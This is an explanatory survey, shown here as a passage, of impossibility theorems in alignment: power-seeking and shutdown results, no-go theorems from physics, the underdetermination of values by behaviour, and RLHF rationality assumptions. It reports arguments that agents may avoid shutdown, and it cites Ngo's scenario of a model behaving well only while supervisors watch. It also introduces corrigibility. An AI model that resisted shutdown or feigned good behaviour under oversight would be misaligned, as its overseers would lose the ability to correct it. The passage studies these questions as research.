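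One possible reply is that the conclusion may hold even if the goals are not equally likely. Suppose every goal that favours shutdown has 99 counterparts that favour avoiding it. If all the goals are equally likely, the agent has a 1% chance of accepting shutdown. To raise that chance to 50%, training has to make each goal that favours shutdown 99 times as likely as each of its counterparts. Training a network to add shifts the odds by far more than that. The outcome depends on which goals training favours, which can't be worked out by counting goals. Training can favour the wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun.

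Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a better reply, though it responds to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney also treats all outcomes alike, but only to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. The equal treatment helps describe how we would expect an agent to behave by default, if we knew nothing about its goals, rather than what training produces.

Tarsney concludes that the idea that agents seek power by default has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. In many situations, nobody can tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. Prediction is easier for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

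This reply avoids Thorstad's objection, but it reduces what the theorem contributes. To show that the default is dangerous, one also has to show that developers can't reliably train it away, and Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether they can.

Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that training would reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking. Their argument does not assume that all reward functions are equally likely. A model with such goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the goals behind its good behaviour. If this is right, training is biased towards dangerous goals. But this is a prediction about how training works, so it needs support from experiments, and counting reward functions adds little support.

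Thorstad seems to be right that the theorem can't give a probability for real models. It is less clear that models will generalise well to the shutdown requests that matter most. The learner that had only seen numbers starting with 0 also generalised from the most similar cases it had seen, but was wrong about all the new ones. Researchers have to test models to find out whether a shutdown request in an emergency is similar enough to the requests in training.

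### What designers can choose

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, similarly argues that theorems about shutdown apply but matter little, because they assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Turner and colleagues may be right that most rearrangements of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown, but designers do not pick one at random. In the robot example, a designer who wants the robot to switch itself off can give that state the highest reward, even though four of the six assignments would have had the opposite effect. Thorstad thinks the theorems show, at most, that designers should use some judgement.

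Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, suggesting that it may be hard to specify reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty can't be assumed without argument. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), considers the possibility that it isn't very hard to train AI systems not to seek power if developers actually try, which evolution did not do with humans. Carlsmith still expects power-seeking by default from systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. This disagreement is about how well developers can control what a system learns, which the theorems do not address.

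Both kinds of objection can become outdated. Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem does not require optimal agents, so critics can no longer object that real agents are never optimal, as they could with the original. Whether a theorem matters can also change with how people use a system. A small chance of ignoring a shutdown request may be acceptable in a program that plays video games, but not in one that runs a power grid.

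## The case that their main use is to list the premises

Some philosophers of science think the main use of an impossibility theorem is to list the premises that researchers could give up. If a goal and several assumptions lead to a contradiction, researchers have to give up at least one of them, and it doesn't have to be the goal. These philosophers think defenders and critics of the theorems both miss this use when they ask whether a theorem applies to real systems.

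Most of the evidence comes from physics, where people call these results no-go theorems. Dardashti (2021) argues in *No-Go Theorems* that physicists have repeatedly abandoned whole lines of research because of theorems that did not justify doing so.

### Five elements of a theorem

Dardashti divides a no-go theorem into five elements. Physicists start with a goal and choose a framework, such as a particular physical theory or pure mathematics. Within that framework, they make physical assumptions and represent them with a mathematical structure. They then derive something that contradicts either the goal or a background assumption, a claim they already accept but did not use in the derivation.

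The same division applies to alignment, where the assumptions are about people and AI systems instead of physics. An example is Arrow's theorem applied to a reward model that learns from several raters.

| Element | In alignment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What developers want the system or method to achieve | Follow the raters when they all agree, and order any two answers using only the raters' views of those two |
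| Physical assumptions | Claims about people, AI systems and their surroundings | There are several raters and at least three answers, and the raters may disagree in any way |
| Mathematical structure | The objects that represent those claims | Complete, transitive rankings |
| Framework | The kind of model in which someone states the theorem | A fixed rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one |
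| Background assumption | Something people accept already | No single rater should decide everything |

A rule that meets this goal does exist, but it makes one rater a dictator, so it contradicts the background assumption.

The proof does not show which element to give up. Standard RLHF drops the second part of the goal, while Nash learning from human feedback drops the collective ranking.

Dardashti thinks physicists tend to give up the goal because nobody has achieved it yet, while everything else looks like established physics. But the mathematical structure often has the weakest support. An experiment can show that a structure is too limited to describe something, but not that every richer structure would fail too. Dardashti therefore recommends treating a no-go theorem, at least at first, as a "go theorem" that suggests things to try.

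### Supersymmetry

A symmetry in physics is a change that leaves the laws the same. Some symmetries act on space and time, such as moving or rotating a whole experiment. Others are internal, such as swapping protons and neutrons, which leaves the strong nuclear force almost the same. In the 1960s physicists used internal symmetries to sort newly discovered particles into families whose members had different charges but the same spin, which is a particle's built-in angular momentum. They hoped to find larger families whose members also differed in spin. Spin is tied to the symmetries of space and time, so this required a symmetry that combined those with the internal ones.

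The attempts failed, and physicists began to prove that such a combination was impossible. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved the best known of these theorems in 1967. They listed five premises, one of which is that only finitely many types of particle exist below any given mass. Under these premises, the two kinds of symmetry can coexist only if neither affects the other. Dardashti reports that the theorem stopped much of the research, even though physicists knew of problems with some of the premises.

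Coleman and Mandula also relied on a premise outside the five, and it was the one that mattered. Physicists describe a continuous symmetry by its generators, the tiny steps that make up larger changes. Coleman and Mandula took it for granted that the generators form a Lie algebra. This means that for any two generators A and B, the commutator AB − BA, which measures how much their order matters, is itself a combination of generators. Supersymmetry adds new generators that follow a similar rule for AB + BA. Each new generator turns a particle into one with a different spin, so a single family can contain particles of different spins. Combining two of the new generators can produce a shift in space and time.

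Three groups discovered supersymmetry independently:

- Yuri Golfand and Evgeny Likhtman published it in Moscow in 1971.
- Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov found it in Kharkov in 1972, while trying to explain why neutrinos appeared to have no mass.
- Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino found it at CERN in 1973 and published it in 1974. They extended a symmetry of early string theory from two dimensions to four.

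According to Dardashti, none of these papers mentioned the Coleman–Mandula theorem and none of the groups was trying to combine the two kinds of symmetry. This isn't quite right about Golfand. Shifman writes in *Introduction to the Yuri Golfand Memorial Volume* that Golfand's search in the late 1960s was partly an attempt to get past such theorems or to prove new ones. In *From Symmetry to Supersymmetry to Supergravity*, Castellani (2025) quotes a similar recollection by Golfand and Likhtman. The other two groups seem to have got past the theorem by accident. The mathematics they needed had existed since the mid-1950s.

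Coleman and Mandula's work remained useful. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius reused many of its ideas to prove that supersymmetry is the only extension of this type that is consistent with relativistic quantum theory. (Experiments have not found the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts.)

### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. A hidden-variable theory would add properties that determine each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann proved that no such theory can satisfy four assumptions that all hold in ordinary quantum mechanics. Many physicists thought this ruled out hidden-variable theories, and *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes the proof's wide acceptance to von Neumann's reputation. As late as 1963, Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron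 called it an "early and rather decisive answer".

In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, Bell (1966) showed that the flaw was von Neumann's assumption that the average of a sum of two quantities is always the sum of their averages. Measuring an electron's spin along the x axis gives 1 or −1, in suitable units, and so does measuring it along the y axis. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity that represents the sum of the two, and measuring that gives √2 or −√2 (about ±1.41). If hidden variables fix every result, the average for a particular electron is just its value, so von Neumann's assumption requires the values themselves to add up. But two numbers that are each 1 or −1 can add up only to 2, 0 or −2.

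Bell pointed out that hidden variables only have to give the right averages over many electrons, and constructed a simple scheme that does this. For electrons whose spin along the x axis is certain to be 1, it gives these values (with rounded percentages):

| Share of electrons | Spin along x | Spin along y | Sum, measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 35% | 1 | −1 | 1.41 |
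| 15% | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The averages add up even though the values do not add up for any of the electrons. This is less strange than it sounds, because a physicist has to measure the sum in a separate experiment, with the magnet turned to a third direction.

Grete Hermann had published the same objection in 1935, but it had little effect. David Bohm had even constructed a working hidden-variable theory in 1952.

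This premise was on the list, unlike the one that supersymmetry dropped. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, find that von Neumann did consider which assumptions might fail for hidden variables, but blamed two others and overlooked this one. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, defends von Neumann, arguing that he claimed only that a hidden-variable theory must have a very different structure from quantum mechanics. Dieks also argues that the assumption about averages merely defines the sum of two quantities that nobody can measure together, so it can't be false.

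Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum. Bell's scheme supports them, because it defines the sum that way and still gives the predictions of quantum mechanics. The dispute continues, and *Hidden Variables* (2024) again tries to rehabilitate von Neumann's analysis.

### Perceptrons

The best-known case in AI concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on single-layer perceptrons in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Let the inputs be 0 or 1, the weights v and w, and the threshold t.

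1. If both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so t is at least 0.
2. If only one input is 1, the answer should be "yes", so v and w are both greater than t.
3. If both inputs are 1, the answer should be "no", so v + w is at most t.

These conditions contradict each other. If v and w are both greater than t, and t is not negative, then v + w is greater than t.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is 1, using weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Another can detect whether both inputs are 1, using the same weights and a threshold of 1.5. A final unit subtracts the "both" answer from the "at least one" answer, and the result is exclusive-or.

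Many people nevertheless concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end. Minsky and Papert encouraged this view with their unproven guess that extra layers would not help much. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, describes about fifteen years of reduced funding, though it notes that the downturn had several causes. *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, also gives money a role. It retells the story as Snow White, with two sister sciences competing for the favour of "Lord DARPA" (the US military's research agency), Minsky and Papert as the huntsman, and their book as the weapon.

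The theorem was explicitly about a single layer, and researchers could easily write down a two-layer network for exclusive-or by hand. They knew which premise to drop but not how to build something useful without it, because they lacked a practical way to train networks with several layers. A suitable method became widely known only in 1986.

### Changing a premise or the goal

Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, compare a theorem's premises to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one combination fails, and people can then try turning a dial. In one of their examples, the US Forest Service had to plan the use of part of the Shoshone National Forest in the mid-1990s, where an oil and gas lease had been proposed. It had to consult the oil company, local industries and government bodies, which disagreed about the plans. Arrow's theorem seems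 to rule out a fair way of combining their rankings.

Freeborn and colleagues suggest relaxing the premise that people may rank the options in any way. The Forest Service had to prepare an environmental impact statement, which put the plans in a natural order. Suppose the order runs from least drilling to most, and everyone likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other plan in a majority vote. The three-voter cycle described earlier can't arise, because every option in it is somebody's last choice, and here nobody ranks the middle option last.

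Freeborn and colleagues mention the natural order and the odd number of voters, but not the requirement that each voter's preferences fall away from their favourite. The result depends on this requirement, because the cycles can return if some people prefer both extremes to a compromise.

They also separate a theorem's goal from the purpose behind it. The Forest Service needed a plan that people would accept and not challenge. A procedure that everyone considers fair may achieve this, even if it does not always produce a ranking.

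In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) shows that changing the goal can change what a theorem rules out. The main example is Bell's 1964 theorem about pairs of particles measured far apart. If hidden variables fix the results and nothing done to one particle affects the other, a certain measure of how closely the results are related can be at most 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2. This counts strongly against theories that make both assumptions if the goal is to describe nature.

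But an engineer may only want to build a machine from ordinary parts that gives the same statistics. Somebody has to bring the two results together to compare them, which gives the parts time to exchange messages, and one bit per pair is enough. Such messages would be a far-fetched explanation of nature, but they are acceptable in a design. For some states of three or more particles, the number of bits needed to cover every possible measurement probably has no limit, so the machine would again be impractical.

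A similar change of goal is possible in alignment. Großmann rules out a general guarantee but accepts that narrower problems may be solvable. An easier goal may still be impossible for other reasons.

### Premises that nobody listed

The main objection to using theorems as lists of premises is that the list may omit the premise that fails. A physicist who had tried dropping each of Coleman and Mandula's five premises in turn would not have found supersymmetry. The missing premise was that a Lie algebra describes every continuous symmetry, which physicists were used to assuming when they used the word "symmetry".

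A theorem by Andrew Gleason seemed to rule out hidden variables without relying on von Neumann's questionable assumption. It requires averages to add up only for quantities that a physicist can measure together. But Bell found that applying the theorem to hidden variables involves an unlisted premise, that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else the physicist measures at the same time. He wrote that "the danger in fact was not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions".

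Checking a proof by computer only partly helps to expose hidden premises. The program needs a precise definition of every term, so a hidden premise has to be written down somewhere. But it may be in a definition that everyone considers harmless, and the program can't check whether a definition fits the world.

The history of physics also gives only mixed support to the idea that theorems are good guides. Castellani writes that the Coleman–Mandula theorem was so precise that it suggested a unique way around it. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the way around was proved unique only after it was found, and two of the three groups that found it had not been looking for one. Dardashti gives other examples of no-go theorems that physicists later evaded, including a 1981 proof that they could not simulate particles such as neutrinos on a grid, which they later did by adding an extra dimension.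 But these examples are all successes, so they don't show how often physicists look for a way around a theorem and fail.

Arrow's and von Neumann's theorems are better examples of useful lists of premises. Economists have examined Arrow's conditions one by one and developed many voting methods as a result. Bell replaced von Neumann's premise with a more reasonable one, that distant particles do not affect each other. The resulting theorem does not assume quantum mechanics. Del Santo and Cardelli point out in *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations* (2018) that theorems of this kind also restrict theories that nobody has thought of yet. But they add that an experiment refutes only the combination of a theorem's assumptions. Bell's assumptions include that experimenters can freely choose what to measure.

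Laudisa (2013) is more sceptical, arguing in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* that a negative theorem matters little if its main conditions are controversial, and that physicists should first say what kinds of thing their theory describes. The equivalent advice in alignment would be to find out what trained models are like before proving theorems about them. This would make it easier to choose relevant premises, but it would not help with systems that don't exist yet.

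Readers of alignment theorems should therefore check the definitions as carefully as the numbered assumptions. Terms such as "agent" and "preference" can include unstated premises, as "symmetry" did. For example, calling an agent a "utility maximiser" assumes that its preferences are complete, and some researchers have since proposed designing agents with incomplete preferences.

Because a theorem may have a hidden premise, it is rarely a good reason on its own to abandon a goal. The chance of a hidden premise is also no reason to assume that a particular AI system escapes the theorem. Physicists who gave up too early lost some years of research, but a developer who wrongly assumes that a theorem does not apply could release a dangerous system. Anyone who claims an exception should be able to name the premise that fails and show that the goal is achievable without it. For exclusive-or, a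 network of three units with its weights specified is enough to show this.

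## Can values be inferred from behaviour alone?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that observing a person's behaviour, however much of it, is not enough to work out what they want. The missing premise is an assumption about how the person makes decisions, which behaviour can't supply. How much this matters in practice depends on how hard it is to find a good enough assumption.

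The theorem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. Researchers developed the method because many goals are easier to demonstrate than to write down. Most people who drive well, for example, could not give a formula for good driving.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two functions. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data would not help. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

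p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p (a function from reward functions to policies) such that p(R) = π. For the proof, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Then p(R) = π for every R.

Suppose a person picks cake over salad. The table lists three interpretations of this choice and what the person loses under each if an AI assistant then serves cake or salad.

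| Reading | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Loss from serving cake | Loss from serving salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anti-rational | Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Always picks cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three readings predict the same choice. An assistant that relies on the rational reading will serve cake, which is the worst option if the anti-rational reading is true. A more believable reading, which fits the choice equally well, is that the person would be happier with salad but gave in to temptation. The rewards might then be 0.2 for cake and 0.6 for salad, so serving cake would lose 0.4.

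The assistant could toss a coin. Its expected loss would then be 1 under both the rational and the anti-rational reading, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann give a general version, which they take from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best expected reward that any policy could achieve and what this policy achieves. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which

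regret ≥ ½ × (the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function)

This is because every reward function R has an opposite, −R. A policy's regret for R and its regret for −R add up to the gap between the best and worst results possible under R. (In the table, the losses in the first two rows add up to 2 for cake and 2 for salad.) So at least one of the two regrets must be half the gap or more.

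Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes no decisions, so nobody can detect it, but it also does no harm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another that remains even when the observer knows exactly how the person plans. The person receives a bonus on entering a state and repays it with interest on leaving. If the interest matches the person's discount factor, the bonus has no effect on behaviour. An observer can often narrow down this ambiguity by watching the same person in other environments. That doesn't work when the planner is unknown, because a planner indifferent to rewards can produce whatever the person does in each new environment too.

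### Why simplicity does not help

A bias towards simple patterns is enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, so an obvious remedy is to choose the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by program length, as Lattimore and Hutter do. They then describe three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy but explain nothing:

- An indifferent planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything.
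- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- An anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

The greedy pair is absurd when applied to a whole life, because it implies that someone who lost their keys, missed a train and forgot a birthday wanted to do all three. It seems sensible when the only evidence is one choice about a slice of cake.

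The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be, for the following reasons:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces π. A program for any compatible pair therefore becomes a program for π with a short addition.
2. Another short addition turns a program for π into a program for a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, this amounts to "give 1 for whatever π does".
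3. A degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most the length of these additions.

If the simplest pair took a million bits and the additions took 200, for example, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,200 bits.

Favouring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we start with a plausible pair of planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and make the planner reverse them back before planning, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few bits. A few bits can still matter, since ten extra bits make a pair about a thousand times less likely under the usual simplicity bias. But neither the theorem nor the person's behaviour establishes which pair has the shorter program.

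These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is "0" and the programs for all other pairs are very long. The simplest pair would then be the true one, but only because the designer already knew which pair was true. Switching between two languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the additions above are short. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

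They also argue that any sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of every such bias. It would also have to settle disputed questions, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and individuals change their minds about what is rational. This part of the argument is informal, because a precise definition of "sensible" would solve much of the problem.

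| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner | Theorem |
| No policy guarantees less than half the maximum regret | Theorem |
| The three degenerate pairs fit any policy | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Theorem for "reasonable" languages |
| A pair and its opposite are of similar complexity | Theorem for "reasonable" languages |
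| A sensible account of a human is much more complex | Conjecture |

If the conjecture is false, simplicity still doesn't help much, because the sensible account can be only a few bits simpler than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the same problem arises when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length.

### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Because the theorem applies to people as much as to computers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A simple one is that people usually choose what they think is good for them, which rules out the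 anti-rational reading of the cake.

Evidence other than behaviour can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are excellent, but Bob is betting as though his are better, and she decides to call. Her decision fits two explanations. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances by his confidence. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, but they would first have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which also requires assumptions.

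*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, because people value many things only as a means to other things. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. An observer who knows a few of her values can then work out many more. The inference relies on the normative assumption that Miriam is rational about means and ends, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that one such assumption might replace a great many observations.

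### Learning biases and rewards together

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much has to be added to behaviour to infer values. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that attributes this behaviour to short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

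Shah and colleagues assumed that each person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption alone doesn't escape the theorem, since a person who consistently maximises a reward is also consistently minimising its opposite. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows the true rewards for some tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate this planning, using simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some of these people were short-sighted, others were overconfident or too cautious, and half of them also chose with some randomness.

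They scored each method by how much reward an ideal planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. These are the averages over all the simulated people:

| What the method assumes | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is rational apart from random errors | 80% |
| The person is close to rational, and the network learns the biases | 86% |
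| The observer knows the rewards for some tasks, and the network learns the biases | 90% |
| None of these, and the network learns everything from behaviour | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When people were perfectly rational, the network in that row was the best at predicting their moves on new grids, getting 72% right, against 64% for the network that started from near-rationality. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Good predictions of behaviour therefore don't show that a program has correctly inferred what people want.

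The missing premise was easy to supply in this experiment, because a rough assumption of rationality raised the score from 3% to 86%. But the simulated people were close to rational, and the tasks were simple. Shah and colleagues were also disappointed by how imprecisely the network planned. When the simulated people were perfectly rational, an exact planning method that assumed rationality scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%.

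A person's mistakes can even make their values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), give the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person goes for the larger one, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which it is. Chan and colleagues also found that a wrong model of the person can lead to large errors, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

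Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this improvement is not guaranteed. They study the three standard models of behaviour, which are perfect rationality and two kinds of noisy rationality, when the observer is slightly wrong about the person's discount factor. Suppose that, in the deposit example described earlier, someone receives 910 on entering a room and repays 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, the two payments cancel, so an observer who assumes 0.91 can't tell whether the deposit is part of the person's rewards. But if the person's discount factor is 0.90, the repayment counts for only 900, and the deposit makes each visit worth an extra 10, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. If the two discount factors are closer together, a larger deposit has the same effect.

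Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they are opposites. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or the model of how actions lead to new situations is even slightly wrong, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. At that distance, the two are nearly unrelated. They conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check the rewards it produces.

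These worst-case results show that a very wrong reward function can fit the evidence, but not that a particular program will select it. A program that avoids huge deposits may do much better. The results also matter less for standard RLHF, where each answer is a single action and there are no later steps to discount.

### Have language models supplied the assumptions?

People often explain online what they wanted and where they went wrong. Novels describe characters who eat cake and regret it, and advice columnists distinguish between what readers want and what they keep doing. A model trained on this text may learn the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann argued are needed to infer values from behaviour.

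Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it. A degenerate pair explains the sentence "I regret eating the cake" as easily as it explains the eating, since the writer may simply have wanted to write it. Learning anything from the sentence requires assuming that people mostly mean what they write. Behaviour can't justify this normative assumption, but almost everyone accepts it, and developers rely on it whenever they take a model's answers about right and wrong at face value.

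Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* is the best-known case that language models have made the problem easier. It discusses the problem of writing down a function that gives the value of any outcome, and doesn't mention the theorem. A system that only understood human values would not solve this problem, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could tell users which outcomes were good or bad, and Barnett thought it did so almost as reliably as an average person. It also generally did what people intended when their instructions left something out. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

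Experiments support part of this argument. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) showed several models people's choices between sets of sweets, and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. The best models gave nearly the same answers as human judges. Both the models and the judges reasoned as though the people choosing were rational.

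People are less rational than that. Liu and colleagues also asked models to predict choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $7. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. For real choices the figure was 0.48. The models therefore seem to have learned the flawed assumption of rationality that people make about each other. An assistant that relies on it may conclude that someone dislikes risk when they actually turned down a good bet because of faulty arithmetic.

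Another missing premise is what else the person could have chosen, and models can help with this too. Picking the cake reveals very little if the salad had sold out. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of two people at a food truck who share one burrito. Their sharing means different things depending on what they could have ordered instead. The paper uses language models to list likely alternatives, a step that earlier tests of such methods usually left out.

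Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a system to act on the right values, and that their complexity matters because it makes them harder to instil. Another commenter pointed out that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Others answered that a person on the phone would lack the context and be too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that decides.

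One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that a much more powerful system would still care under stronger pressure to succeed.

Barnett seems to be right about the question the theorem addresses, which is about finding out what people want. Yudkowsky also thinks an advanced system could do that, but he objects that this was never the main difficulty. His objection makes the theorem less important to alignment, but it doesn't make it easier to build a system that acts on what it knows.

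The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Barnett means what people say when asked, while some of his critics mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Language models can report the first fairly well. Text contains only hints of the second, and someone would have to decide which changes of mind count as improvements, which requires a much stronger assumption than taking people at their word.

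### The assumption inside RLHF

RLHF also relies on a model of human rationality. The formula that turns rewards into predicted choices usually leaves out a parameter β, because developers set it to 1. In full, it is

probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

If β is 0, the rater picks between the two answers at random. If β is very large, the rater almost always picks the answer with the higher reward, and if β is negative, the rater tends to pick the worse one. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so developers have to assume that raters prefer good answers to bad ones, because no number of comparisons can show it. This is another example of the theorem's reversed pair, but here the assumption is hardly controversial, since nobody seriously believes that raters are trying to pick bad answers.

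The assumption that β is the same for every rater and every question is more doubtful. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that when raters want different things, choices between two answers can't reveal how many kinds of rater there are, and that developers would need rankings of at least three answers to find out. A single β also treats mistakes as random noise, but many mistakes are systematic. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. If 80% of raters make this mistake, the standard formula scores the wrong answer about 1.4 points higher, and hiring more raters doesn't correct this.

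*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply a better assumption. For each comparison, the model estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a known bias. If that probability is high, the method sets β close to 0, so the comparison has little effect on the rewards. The method never makes β negative, so it discounts choices that are probably biased but does not treat them as evidence for the opposite preference.

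They tested the method on questions about 29 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model gave the right answer 42% of the time before training. Ordinary training on these ratings lowered this to about 2%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 68%. Other fixed values of β did as badly as the usual one, as expected, because changing β for every comparison at once only rescales the rewards.

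The results depended on how well the judging model could recognise each bias. The final score was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher where it was barely better than guessing. The judge also got some biases backwards, which Horter and colleagues corrected with 20 labelled examples of each type. People therefore still had to supply a few judgements about what counts as a bias.

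This is encouraging, but every question in the test had a right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences can be paternalistic, and defend it only for biases that psychologists have long studied. There is no consensus about whether someone who picks cake over salad is making a mistake. Asking people can sometimes help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that draws a person's attention to something they may have neglected, requests new demonstrations, and then gives the old and new demonstrations different rationality parameters.

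Researchers now apply the same methods to AI systems. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) infers how much an agent values different states from its actions, again assuming that it is rational apart from random errors. A good fit can't confirm that assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly what a noisily rational agent would do under some reward function, which need not be the agent's own. People have much less experience judging the mistakes of language models than those of other people, so a good normative assumption may be harder to find for language models.

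## What the shutdown theorems prove

If an AI system has the wrong goals, people may still be able to switch it off. Several theorems suggest that a capable agent would interfere with its off switch. They assume an agent with orderly preferences and show what it would do about the switch, so their importance depends on how closely real AI systems resemble that agent. Unlike the theorems that count reward functions, they don't depend on how likely each goal is.

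### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They make four demands:

- The system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
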